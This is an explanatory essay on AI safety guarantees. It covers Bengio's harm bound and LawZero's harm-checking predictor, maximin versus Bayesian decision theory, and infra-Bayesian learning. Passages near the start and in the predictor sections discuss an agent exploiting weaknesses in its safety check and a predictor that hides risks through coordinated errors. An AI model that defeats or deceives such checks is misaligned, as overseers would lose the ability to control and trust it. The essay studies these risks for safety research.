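Bengio told 80,000 Hours that no imperfect check can withstand an agent determined to defeat it, and offered two remedies. The check could estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject an action when the estimate is low. Developers could also train the agent and the check together, as parts of the same network, so that the agent never learns to exploit situations where the check is unreliable. The first remedy fails when the check rates a wrong answer as reliable. The second is more promising, but it doesn't apply to agents that someone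 else has already trained, and Bengio hopes to attach the check to those agents first.

### Is the true theory on the committee?

The harm bound assumes that the agent's theories include an accurate model of everything relevant to harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the bound, accepts the proofs but argues that nobody can verify this assumption independently, because doing so would amount to solving the safety problem that the bound was meant to address.

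An example from Bengio and colleagues shows what can happen if the assumption fails. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two theories, that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100. A difference of 100 gives one theory odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 over the other. As the tosses continue, the agent will become almost certain of each false theory in turn, infinitely often.

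According to the critique, the bound then offers no approximate guarantee either. Bengio and colleagues note that for independent data, the posterior still concentrates on whichever theories predict the data best. This offers little reassurance, because a theory can predict ordinary events very well and be badly wrong about rare disasters.

But the charge of circularity seems too strong. A designer can include the true theory without knowing which one it is, by giving every computer program a positive prior. This also meets the critique's objection that the proofs need theories that can be numbered, since programs can be. The main difficulty is that α must then be very small. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰, and a guarantee with a 5% chance of failure needs α to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². An α that small would admit so many theories that, under at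 least one of them, almost anything the agent might do would probably be harmful.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption on similar grounds in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, arguing that ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. They also change the check.

### LawZero's predictor

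Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported that LawZero aims to build a "Scientist AI" that understands and predicts the world without acting in it. Its central component is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The predictor's training data separate verified facts from records of what people have said. A claim that the Earth is flat therefore counts only as evidence that someone made the claim, and the predictor has to explain why they made it. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

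The predictor also checks its own answers. Before the system releases one, it estimates the probability of harm if it gives the answer, p₁, and if it withholds it, p₀. It withholds the answer if

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

reaches a set limit. This quantity is the increase in the log-odds of harm. By this measure, raising a risk from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as serious as raising it from a third to a half. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance that they would at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer.

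Both probabilities are meant to match an average over theories, so the check no longer depends on the worst plausible theory. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the system doesn't answer. Under one theory, which has a posterior probability of 1 in 10,000, answering would raise the risk to 20%, and under all the others it would leave the risk unchanged. The average risk rises only to 0.102%, and the log-odds by 0.02, so almost any limit would allow the answer. A worst-case check would block it if that theory were in the set.

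LawZero's design thus avoids the search for a cautious theory and much of the overcaution, but it gives up the protection that comes from heeding a minority theory that is right. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues still recommend safety margins and withholding answers when the predictor may be far from the true posterior. These measures guard against errors in computing the average, but not against a correctly computed average that is wrong.

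#### A guarantee against a different danger

The new theorem concerns a predictor that hides risks. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues compare predictors that are equally far from the true posterior. A dangerous one would have to make many coordinated errors, each letting a harmful plan go a little further. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and K the largest factor by which training can increase that share. At every stage of training,

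P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ K · R

In their example, predictors check a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users and sends each of them 100 crucial replies. If one predictor in 100 would wrongly approve any given reply, and these errors were independent, the chance of a predictor wrongly approving all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example makes R look smaller than it may be, because a single misunderstanding of how people become dependent on a chatbot could produce all 10,000 errors. Such shared errors arise easily. All of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, for example, learned to overrate lists.

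Neither K nor R can be calculated in practice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that K should be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. That is a good reason to expect no deliberate pressure toward dangerous predictors, but training could still favor them by accident.

The theorem also measures harm by the ideal posterior, which may miss a danger if the data are inadequate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave this problem open, although the earlier worst-case bound addressed it. They also have to assume that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk, though in the exploding bandit they did. One remedy they propose is to divide a fixed risk budget among the answers.

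#### From predictor to agent

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* also objects that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent by adding software that uses it to find the action most likely to achieve a goal. No theorem about training can prevent this. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that, after the check, LawZero next plans to build such an agent, which would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The agent would still separate seeking reward from avoiding harm, but it would use average beliefs for both.

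According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the more immediate plan is a tool that companies could attach to their existing models. The July 2026 paper specifies what the training data should look like but gives no finished method for preparing it. It leaves practical tests and an efficient way to approximate the posterior to future work.

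## Is it rational to judge an action by its worst plausible theory?

LawZero's predictor averages over theories, in line with the standard account of rational choice. In this account, a rational agent assigns one probability to each event and gives each outcome a utility, a number that measures how much the agent values it. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived this rule from axioms, basic conditions that preferences should satisfy.

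Another statistician, Abraham Wald, had already proposed the minimax rule, which picks the option whose largest expected loss is smallest. Since a loss is a negative reward, this is the same as the maximin rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote Wald's view that the rule is generally reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. Savage suggested minimizing the largest regret instead, which favors B over C in the three-theory example.

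### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) presents the best-known case against a single set of probabilities. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's version, urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 balls, each black or red, but in unknown proportions. You can win $100 by correctly betting on the color of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't care which color they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A.

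No probability fits both choices. Let p be the chance of drawing black from urn B. Someone who would rather bet on black from urn A than from urn B must think p is less than 0.5. If they would also rather bet on red from urn A, they must think 1 − p is less than 0.5, which means p is more than 0.5. Yet Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and consistently.

Maximin explains the choices. Suppose you think urn B contains between 30 and 70 black balls, and you value each bet by its expected winnings.

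| Bet | 30 black balls in urn B | 70 black balls in urn B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either color from urn A | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Black from urn B | $30 | $70 | $30 |
| Red from urn B | $70 | $30 | $30 |
| A color from urn B, chosen by tossing a coin | $50 | $50 | $50 |

The last row shows a hedge. Tossing a coin to choose between two bets that are each worth $30 in the worst case gives a bet worth $50 in the worst case, because no mixture of balls is bad for both colors.

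A dealer might try to exploit these preferences. Suppose you hold both bets on urn B, so you are certain to win $100. The dealer offers to exchange each bet for the matching one on urn A, for a $1 fee each time. If you consider each bet alone, you accept both exchanges and end up with a certain $98. But if you apply maximin to everything you hold, you refuse the first exchange, because it would lower your worst-case expected payoff from $100 to $79. An agent that follows maximin is therefore safe from this trick only if it applies the rule to all its commitments together.

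#### Can the utility function provide the caution?

A Bayesian may reply that caution belongs in the utility function. If losing $100 hurts you more than winning $100 pleases you, you will refuse an even bet without assuming the worst case. This explains much ordinary caution, but it can't explain the urn choices. Every bet there pays either $100 or nothing, so whatever utilities you give those two outcomes, you should prefer the bet with the better chance of winning, and the contradiction about p remains.

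The Bayesian could treat losing a bet with unknown odds as a worse outcome than losing one with known odds. This preserves expected utility but makes it compatible with almost any behavior. A more useful compromise applies a curved function to each theory's expected reward instead of to the outcomes, as the exponential score over the posterior did earlier. This still uses the theories' probabilities, but it makes hedges more valuable than the bets they combine, so it violates the same axiom as maximin.

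### Which axiom gives way

Ellsberg's example describes what people do, and they could be making a mistake. Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose paper appeared in final form in 1989, asked what someone must accept to end up with maximin. They consider bets whose prizes depend on an unknown state of the world, and require preferences to satisfy six axioms:

1. *Weak order.* You can compare any two bets, and if f is at least as good as g and g at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h.
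2. *Certainty independence.* If you prefer f to g, you still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with a prize that doesn't depend on the state.
3. *Continuity.* If f is better than g and g better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
4. *Monotonicity.* A bet that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
5. *Uncertainty aversion.* If two bets are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
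6. *Non-degeneracy.* You prefer at least one bet to another.

They prove that your preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when you rank every bet f by

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where u is a utility function that isn't constant and C is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the states. The set is unique.

They weakened the second axiom. Ordinary expected utility requires independence for mixtures with *any* third bet h. The argument is that if a coin decides whether you get h, then h shouldn't affect how you rank the alternatives. The urns show why someone might disagree. Betting on black and betting on red from urn B are equally good. But if you mix each with a bet on red from urn B, the first becomes the $50 hedge, while the second remains a bet on red, worth $30. Full independence forbids this change in ranking, but certainty independence allows it because it covers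 only mixtures with a constant prize, which can't hedge anything.

The proof translates the axioms into properties of the score. Certainty independence means that adding a constant to a bet's utilities adds the same constant to its score, and doubling the utilities doubles the score. Uncertainty aversion makes the score concave, so a mixture of bets scores at least as high as the average of their scores. A function with these properties is the minimum of a collection of linear functions, and monotonicity ensures that each linear function averages the bet's utilities under some probability distribution.

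Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that maximin is a coherent way to choose, but not that it is required. An agent that averages over theories also satisfies all six axioms, because its C contains only one distribution. The theorem also doesn't connect C to evidence, so it gives a designer no reason to choose one value of β or α over another.

#### A charge instead of a boundary

In 2006, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini weakened certainty independence further and got what they called variational preferences. These replace the set with a charge c(P) on each distribution:

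min over P of [E_P[u(f)] + c(P)]

If the penalty is zero for models in C and infinite for all others, the result is maximin. If the penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a nominal model, the result is the penalized adversary described earlier.

The two rules respond differently to the size of a bet. Suppose the softer rule adds a penalty of 500 × (p − 0.5)² to a bet's expected winnings when the chance of black is p, and scores the bet by the lowest total. For a $100 bet on black from urn B, the lowest total is at p = 0.4, and the score is 40 + 5 = $45, which is 10% less than the bet's value at p = 0.5. For a $10 bet, the lowest total is at p = 0.49, and the score is $4.95, which is 1% less. A maximin agent that allows any p from 0.4 to 0.6 takes 20% off both bets. It seems sensible to be more cautious when more is at stake, so here the softer rule is arguably better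 as well as less pessimistic.

### Should probabilities count inside the set?

Maximin gives an improbable theory in the plausible set as much influence as a probable one. Gilboa and Schmeidler have a good answer to this objection when the decision-maker can't assign probabilities to the theories, because there is then no basis for weighting them differently. The answer works less well for Cohen and Hutter's agent, which calculates a posterior over theories and uses it to choose the plausible set, but then discards it when judging actions by the worst theory in that set.

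The axioms don't require the agent to judge an action by its worst plausible theory. The set C contains distributions over theories, and these can stay close to the posterior. For example, each distribution in the set could give 80% of its weight to the posterior and 20% to any mixture of theories. In the three-theory example, action B then scores 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.524, action C scores 0.5 and action A scores 0.448. The agent takes B, and the theories' probabilities still affect its choice. Ignoring those probabilities is a special case in which the set C contains every distribution over the plausible theories.

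The practical reason to judge an action entirely by its worst plausible theory is to protect against disasters whose probability the agent may underestimate. As with LawZero's predictor, an average gives almost no influence to a very improbable theory that predicts disaster, even if that theory is right.

A sharp boundary around the set also makes choices change abruptly. When Theory 3 enters the set, for example, B's score drops from 0.7 to 0.1. An averaging agent can switch suddenly too, but only between actions it rates almost equally. Penalizing the adversary for choosing less probable theories keeps the score from jumping. Suppose the penalty, which is added to the action's value under the chosen theory, is half the natural logarithm of how many times less probable that theory is than the most probable one. B then scores about 0.56, still more than C's 0.5, and its score changes gradually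 as Theory 3 gains or loses probability.

#### The meteor

Strange theories are harder to deal with. Under one such theory, a meteor is about to kill everyone, so saying goodbye to friends is worth 0.01 and everything else is worth 0. An agent that includes this theory in its plausible set alongside ordinary ones may spend every day saying goodbye.

An agent can avoid this by averaging over some questions and taking the worst case over others. If it gives the meteor a probability of 5% and applies maximin only within the remaining 95%, goodbyes gain just 0.0005 from the meteor theory. A theory under which nothing the agent does matters doesn't affect its choice, because it adds the same amount to every action's score. But someone must then decide which doubts to assign probabilities to. If the designer gives a small probability to a real danger, the agent will largely ignore it, just as an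 ordinary Bayesian would.

### When new evidence upsets the plan

Maximin can also make an agent abandon its own plan when nothing unexpected has happened. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) gives a simple example. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". Under the first theory, it earns 1 for naming the result correctly and 0 otherwise. Under the second, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

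Saying "tails" after tails is best under the first theory and harmless under the second. The best answer after heads is less obvious. The table leaves out randomized plans.

| Plan | First theory | Second theory | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent plans to say "tails" however the coin lands. The coin then lands heads, which had a probability of one half under both theories, so the agent still can't tell which is true. Saying either word now earns 1 under one theory and 0 under the other, so the worst case is 0 either way. The agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan, and a tiny bonus for saying "heads" would make it switch.

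Kosoy and Appel fix this by keeping two numbers for each theory. One, m, is the probability that the theory gave to what happened. The other, b, is the part of the plan's expected reward that came from what didn't happen. The agent then scores each option by the lowest value of

m · (expected reward from here on) + b

Here m is 0.5 for both theories, while b is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Saying "tails" scores 0.5 under the first theory and 0.75 under the second, while saying "heads" scores 1 and 0.25. The worst case is therefore 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent keeps to its plan and says "tails". Even though the coin didn't land tails, the agent needs to remember b to choose as it would have chosen in advance.

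Rectangular sets remove the conflict differently, by letting the adversary use one theory after heads and the other after tails. Both plans are then worth only 0.25 from the start. The agent is consistent because it never assigns a higher value to the plan of always saying "tails".

#### Refusing free information

The same flaw can make an agent refuse free information. Suppose it holds a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin has landed heads, and it can exchange the bet for a certain $40. The bet has an expected value of $50, so the agent keeps it. Now someone offers to draw a ball from urn B and say whether it matches the coin, with black matching heads and red matching tails.

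If they match, the chance of heads becomes the chance of black, which could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. If they don't, it becomes the chance of red, which has the same range. Either way, the bet's worst case falls to $30, so the agent takes the $40. An agent that foresees this would rather not learn whether they match. A Bayesian with one prior never has a reason to refuse such free information.

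This objection applies to recalculating the worst case after each observation, not to maximin itself. An agent that chooses a complete plan at the start can plan to ignore the answer, so learning it can't lower the plan's worst case. Cohen and Hutter's agent recalculates at every step, so it may change its plans in this way. Their safety theorem still holds because it depends only on which theories are in the set when the agent acts.

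### When every theory is false

Cohen and Hutter's theorem depends on realizability, an assumption that is probably false for any agent that someone could run in a realistic setting. The world contains the agent itself, along with people and other machines that may be more complicated than it is, and an agent can't exactly simulate something that takes more computation than it has.

A Bayesian agent whose theories are all false may still do well enough, or its beliefs may never settle. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that believes a sequence of heads and tails comes from a coin with some fixed bias. If the results alternate, its estimate of the probability of heads approaches 50%, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable summary. If the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate never converges.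 At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next run is of the other side and is twice as long. The agent keeps favoring the wrong side for about the first third of that run.

An opponent can increase the losses from such errors. In another of Gelb's examples, the opponent chooses one of two yes-or-no questions, and Bob, a Bayesian, may bet on the answer. He wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so Bob expects to gain $0.05 per bet. But the opponent knows the answers and can predict Bob's bets, so it asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right about both, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses $0.475 per bet on average.

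Ingrid, the other character, makes no assumption about how the opponent chooses. Every bet has a negative worst case, so she declines. If the opponent were choosing at random, her caution would cost her $0.05 a question.

#### Theories with gaps

Ingrid's reasoning is an example of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Kosoy and Appel developed for worlds too complicated to model exactly. Its hypotheses can describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second bit in a sequence is 0, with no claim about the other bits. Mathematically, this hypothesis is the set of all complete theories in which every second bit is 0. The agent judges an action by the theory in this set under which the action does worst. Kosoy and Appel imagine that an adversary called Murphy chooses that theory.

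Suppose the agent can bet on each bit, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or pass and earn 0.6. Under the hypothesis that every second bit is 0, it bets on 0 at those bits and passes on the rest, for a guaranteed average of 0.8. The guarantee holds even if no computer could predict the other bits. The agent only needs one of its hypotheses to be correct about the part of the world it describes, which is much easier to achieve than a complete and exact theory.

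The agent can also have a prior over several hypotheses like this one. It takes the worst case within each and averages across them, so it can still learn from experience which regularities are real. The overview of Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes another use, in which an agent groups many detailed states into a few coarse ones. The agent can then have a guarantee about its performance in the full world without knowing exactly what happens within each group.

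Cohen and Hutter's agent assumes realizability and uses pessimism to avoid traps, whereas infra-Bayesianism uses pessimism to cope with knowledge that will always be incomplete. An infra-Bayesian agent that learns by trial and error could still fall into a trap, so infra-Bayesian learning results need some other protection, such as a world that starts afresh after each episode.

### Learning without a true theory

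Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove bounds on how fast such an agent can learn. Each of its models assigns every action a convex set of distributions over what the agent might observe. At every step, the environment may pick any distribution in the set, and may base its choice on everything the agent has done so far. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but not people, who may react to it in unexpected ways.

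Since no fixed best policy need exist, they measure regret against the model's guarantee. Over T steps, the regret for a model M is

T · (maximin value of M) − expected total reward

in the worst environment that M allows. Several models can be true at once. If one guarantees 0.4 per step and another 0.6, an agent with low regret for both earns about 0.6 or more. It may still miss an opportunity to earn 0.9 if no model describes the pattern that makes this possible. Measuring regret against the best policy in hindsight would be more demanding, but in some of these problems that regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

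Appel and Kosoy's algorithm makes forecasts by imitating a prediction market. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the market's forecast contradicts it. The market's total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can profit forever, and the forecasts must eventually be consistent with every true model. But a forecast can be consistent with a true model and still be too optimistic. Suppose the model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for some action, and the actual reward is 0.8, but the market keeps forecasting 0.9. To correct this, they add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

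They apply the theory to robust MDPs with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. If the agent plays T episodes, its regret grows at most as

H · √(S³AT)

apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as H² · (SAT²)^(1/3), although one factor of H there comes from allowing larger rewards. With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on total regret rises by a factor of 10 and the old one by a factor of about 22.

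However, the new bound depends much more heavily on the number of states. Ignoring H, constants and logarithms, it is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and 2 actions. Appel and Kosoy also improve an earlier regret bound for a family of bandit problems, so that it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions needed to describe a model instead of the square of that number. Neither result comes with an efficient algorithm, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether robust MDPs have an efficient algorithm whose regret grows as √T.

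### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a working agent for problems with no changing state, such as bandits. The agent stores a short list of theories with the two numbers described above, and picks the policy with the best worst case. When the list had only one theory, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits, as it should.

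In their next test, the first arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's was between 0.4 and 0.8. The chances could change at every step, possibly set by an adversary. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, this earns 0.3 less per step on average than the first arm would, while always choosing the first arm can earn 0.5 less than the second. But the Bayesian agents used for comparison were certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

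#### The trapped arm

The most informative test had two arms, one that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another that did so with probability 0.3. The agents did not know which was which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm sometimes gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was which, but took the worst case over whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

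| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the pessimistic agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with a correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent acts on a randomly drawn theory, barely helped with the wrong prior, giving a median regret of 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, though, the pessimist's median regret was 99 times the Bayesian's. The figures fit runs of 100 steps in which each choice of the worse arm loses 0.4, so the pessimist chose the worse arm 99 times in a typical safe run.

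The wrong prior was also extreme. The figures imply that choosing the better arm gains 0.4 on average in a safe world but loses 9.6 in a risky one, where that arm is trapped. A Bayesian that knows which arm is better should therefore avoid it if the chance of a risky world is above 4%. Even a rough prior of 10% would have produced cautious behavior. The pessimistic agent didn't need that probability, but its designers still had to think of the trap and include it among the theories.

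#### Newcomb's problem

Aryal and colleagues also tested a world that responds to the agent's policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1, and an opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent may take the opaque box or both. If it takes only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor's accuracy is q, the expected reward is

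10 · [p(2q − 1) + 1 − q] + 1 − p

With q = 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 and always taking both earns $2. Taking one box is better whenever q is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that an agent that learns the values of actions can settle only on a policy whose actions are best given that the agent follows that policy. Such an agent can't settle on taking one box, because once the predictor has acted on the policy, taking both boxes always earns $1 more.

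The infra-Bayesian agent succeeded because it compared whole policies, including their effect on the prediction. It didn't have to learn anything, since Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Pessimism played no part because chance was the only uncertainty left. An ordinary agent that maximized the same formula would make the same choice.

In the original theory, the worst-case rule is part of the reason the agent takes one box. Kosoy and Appel represent a perfect predictor by one environment for each possible prediction, and give the agent an infinite reward if it ever proves the prediction wrong. The worst case is therefore always the environment with the correct prediction, so taking one box is worth $10 and taking both is worth $1. This "Nirvana trick" looks like a roundabout way of ruling out wrong predictions by hand. Appel later wrote that it had seemed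 a weird hack at first but follows naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

The implementation handles only a small number of hypotheses and outcomes, and its regret still grows linearly with time. Aryal and colleagues are working on multi-step decisions, where keeping to a plan as evidence arrives would matter much more than it does in a bandit problem.
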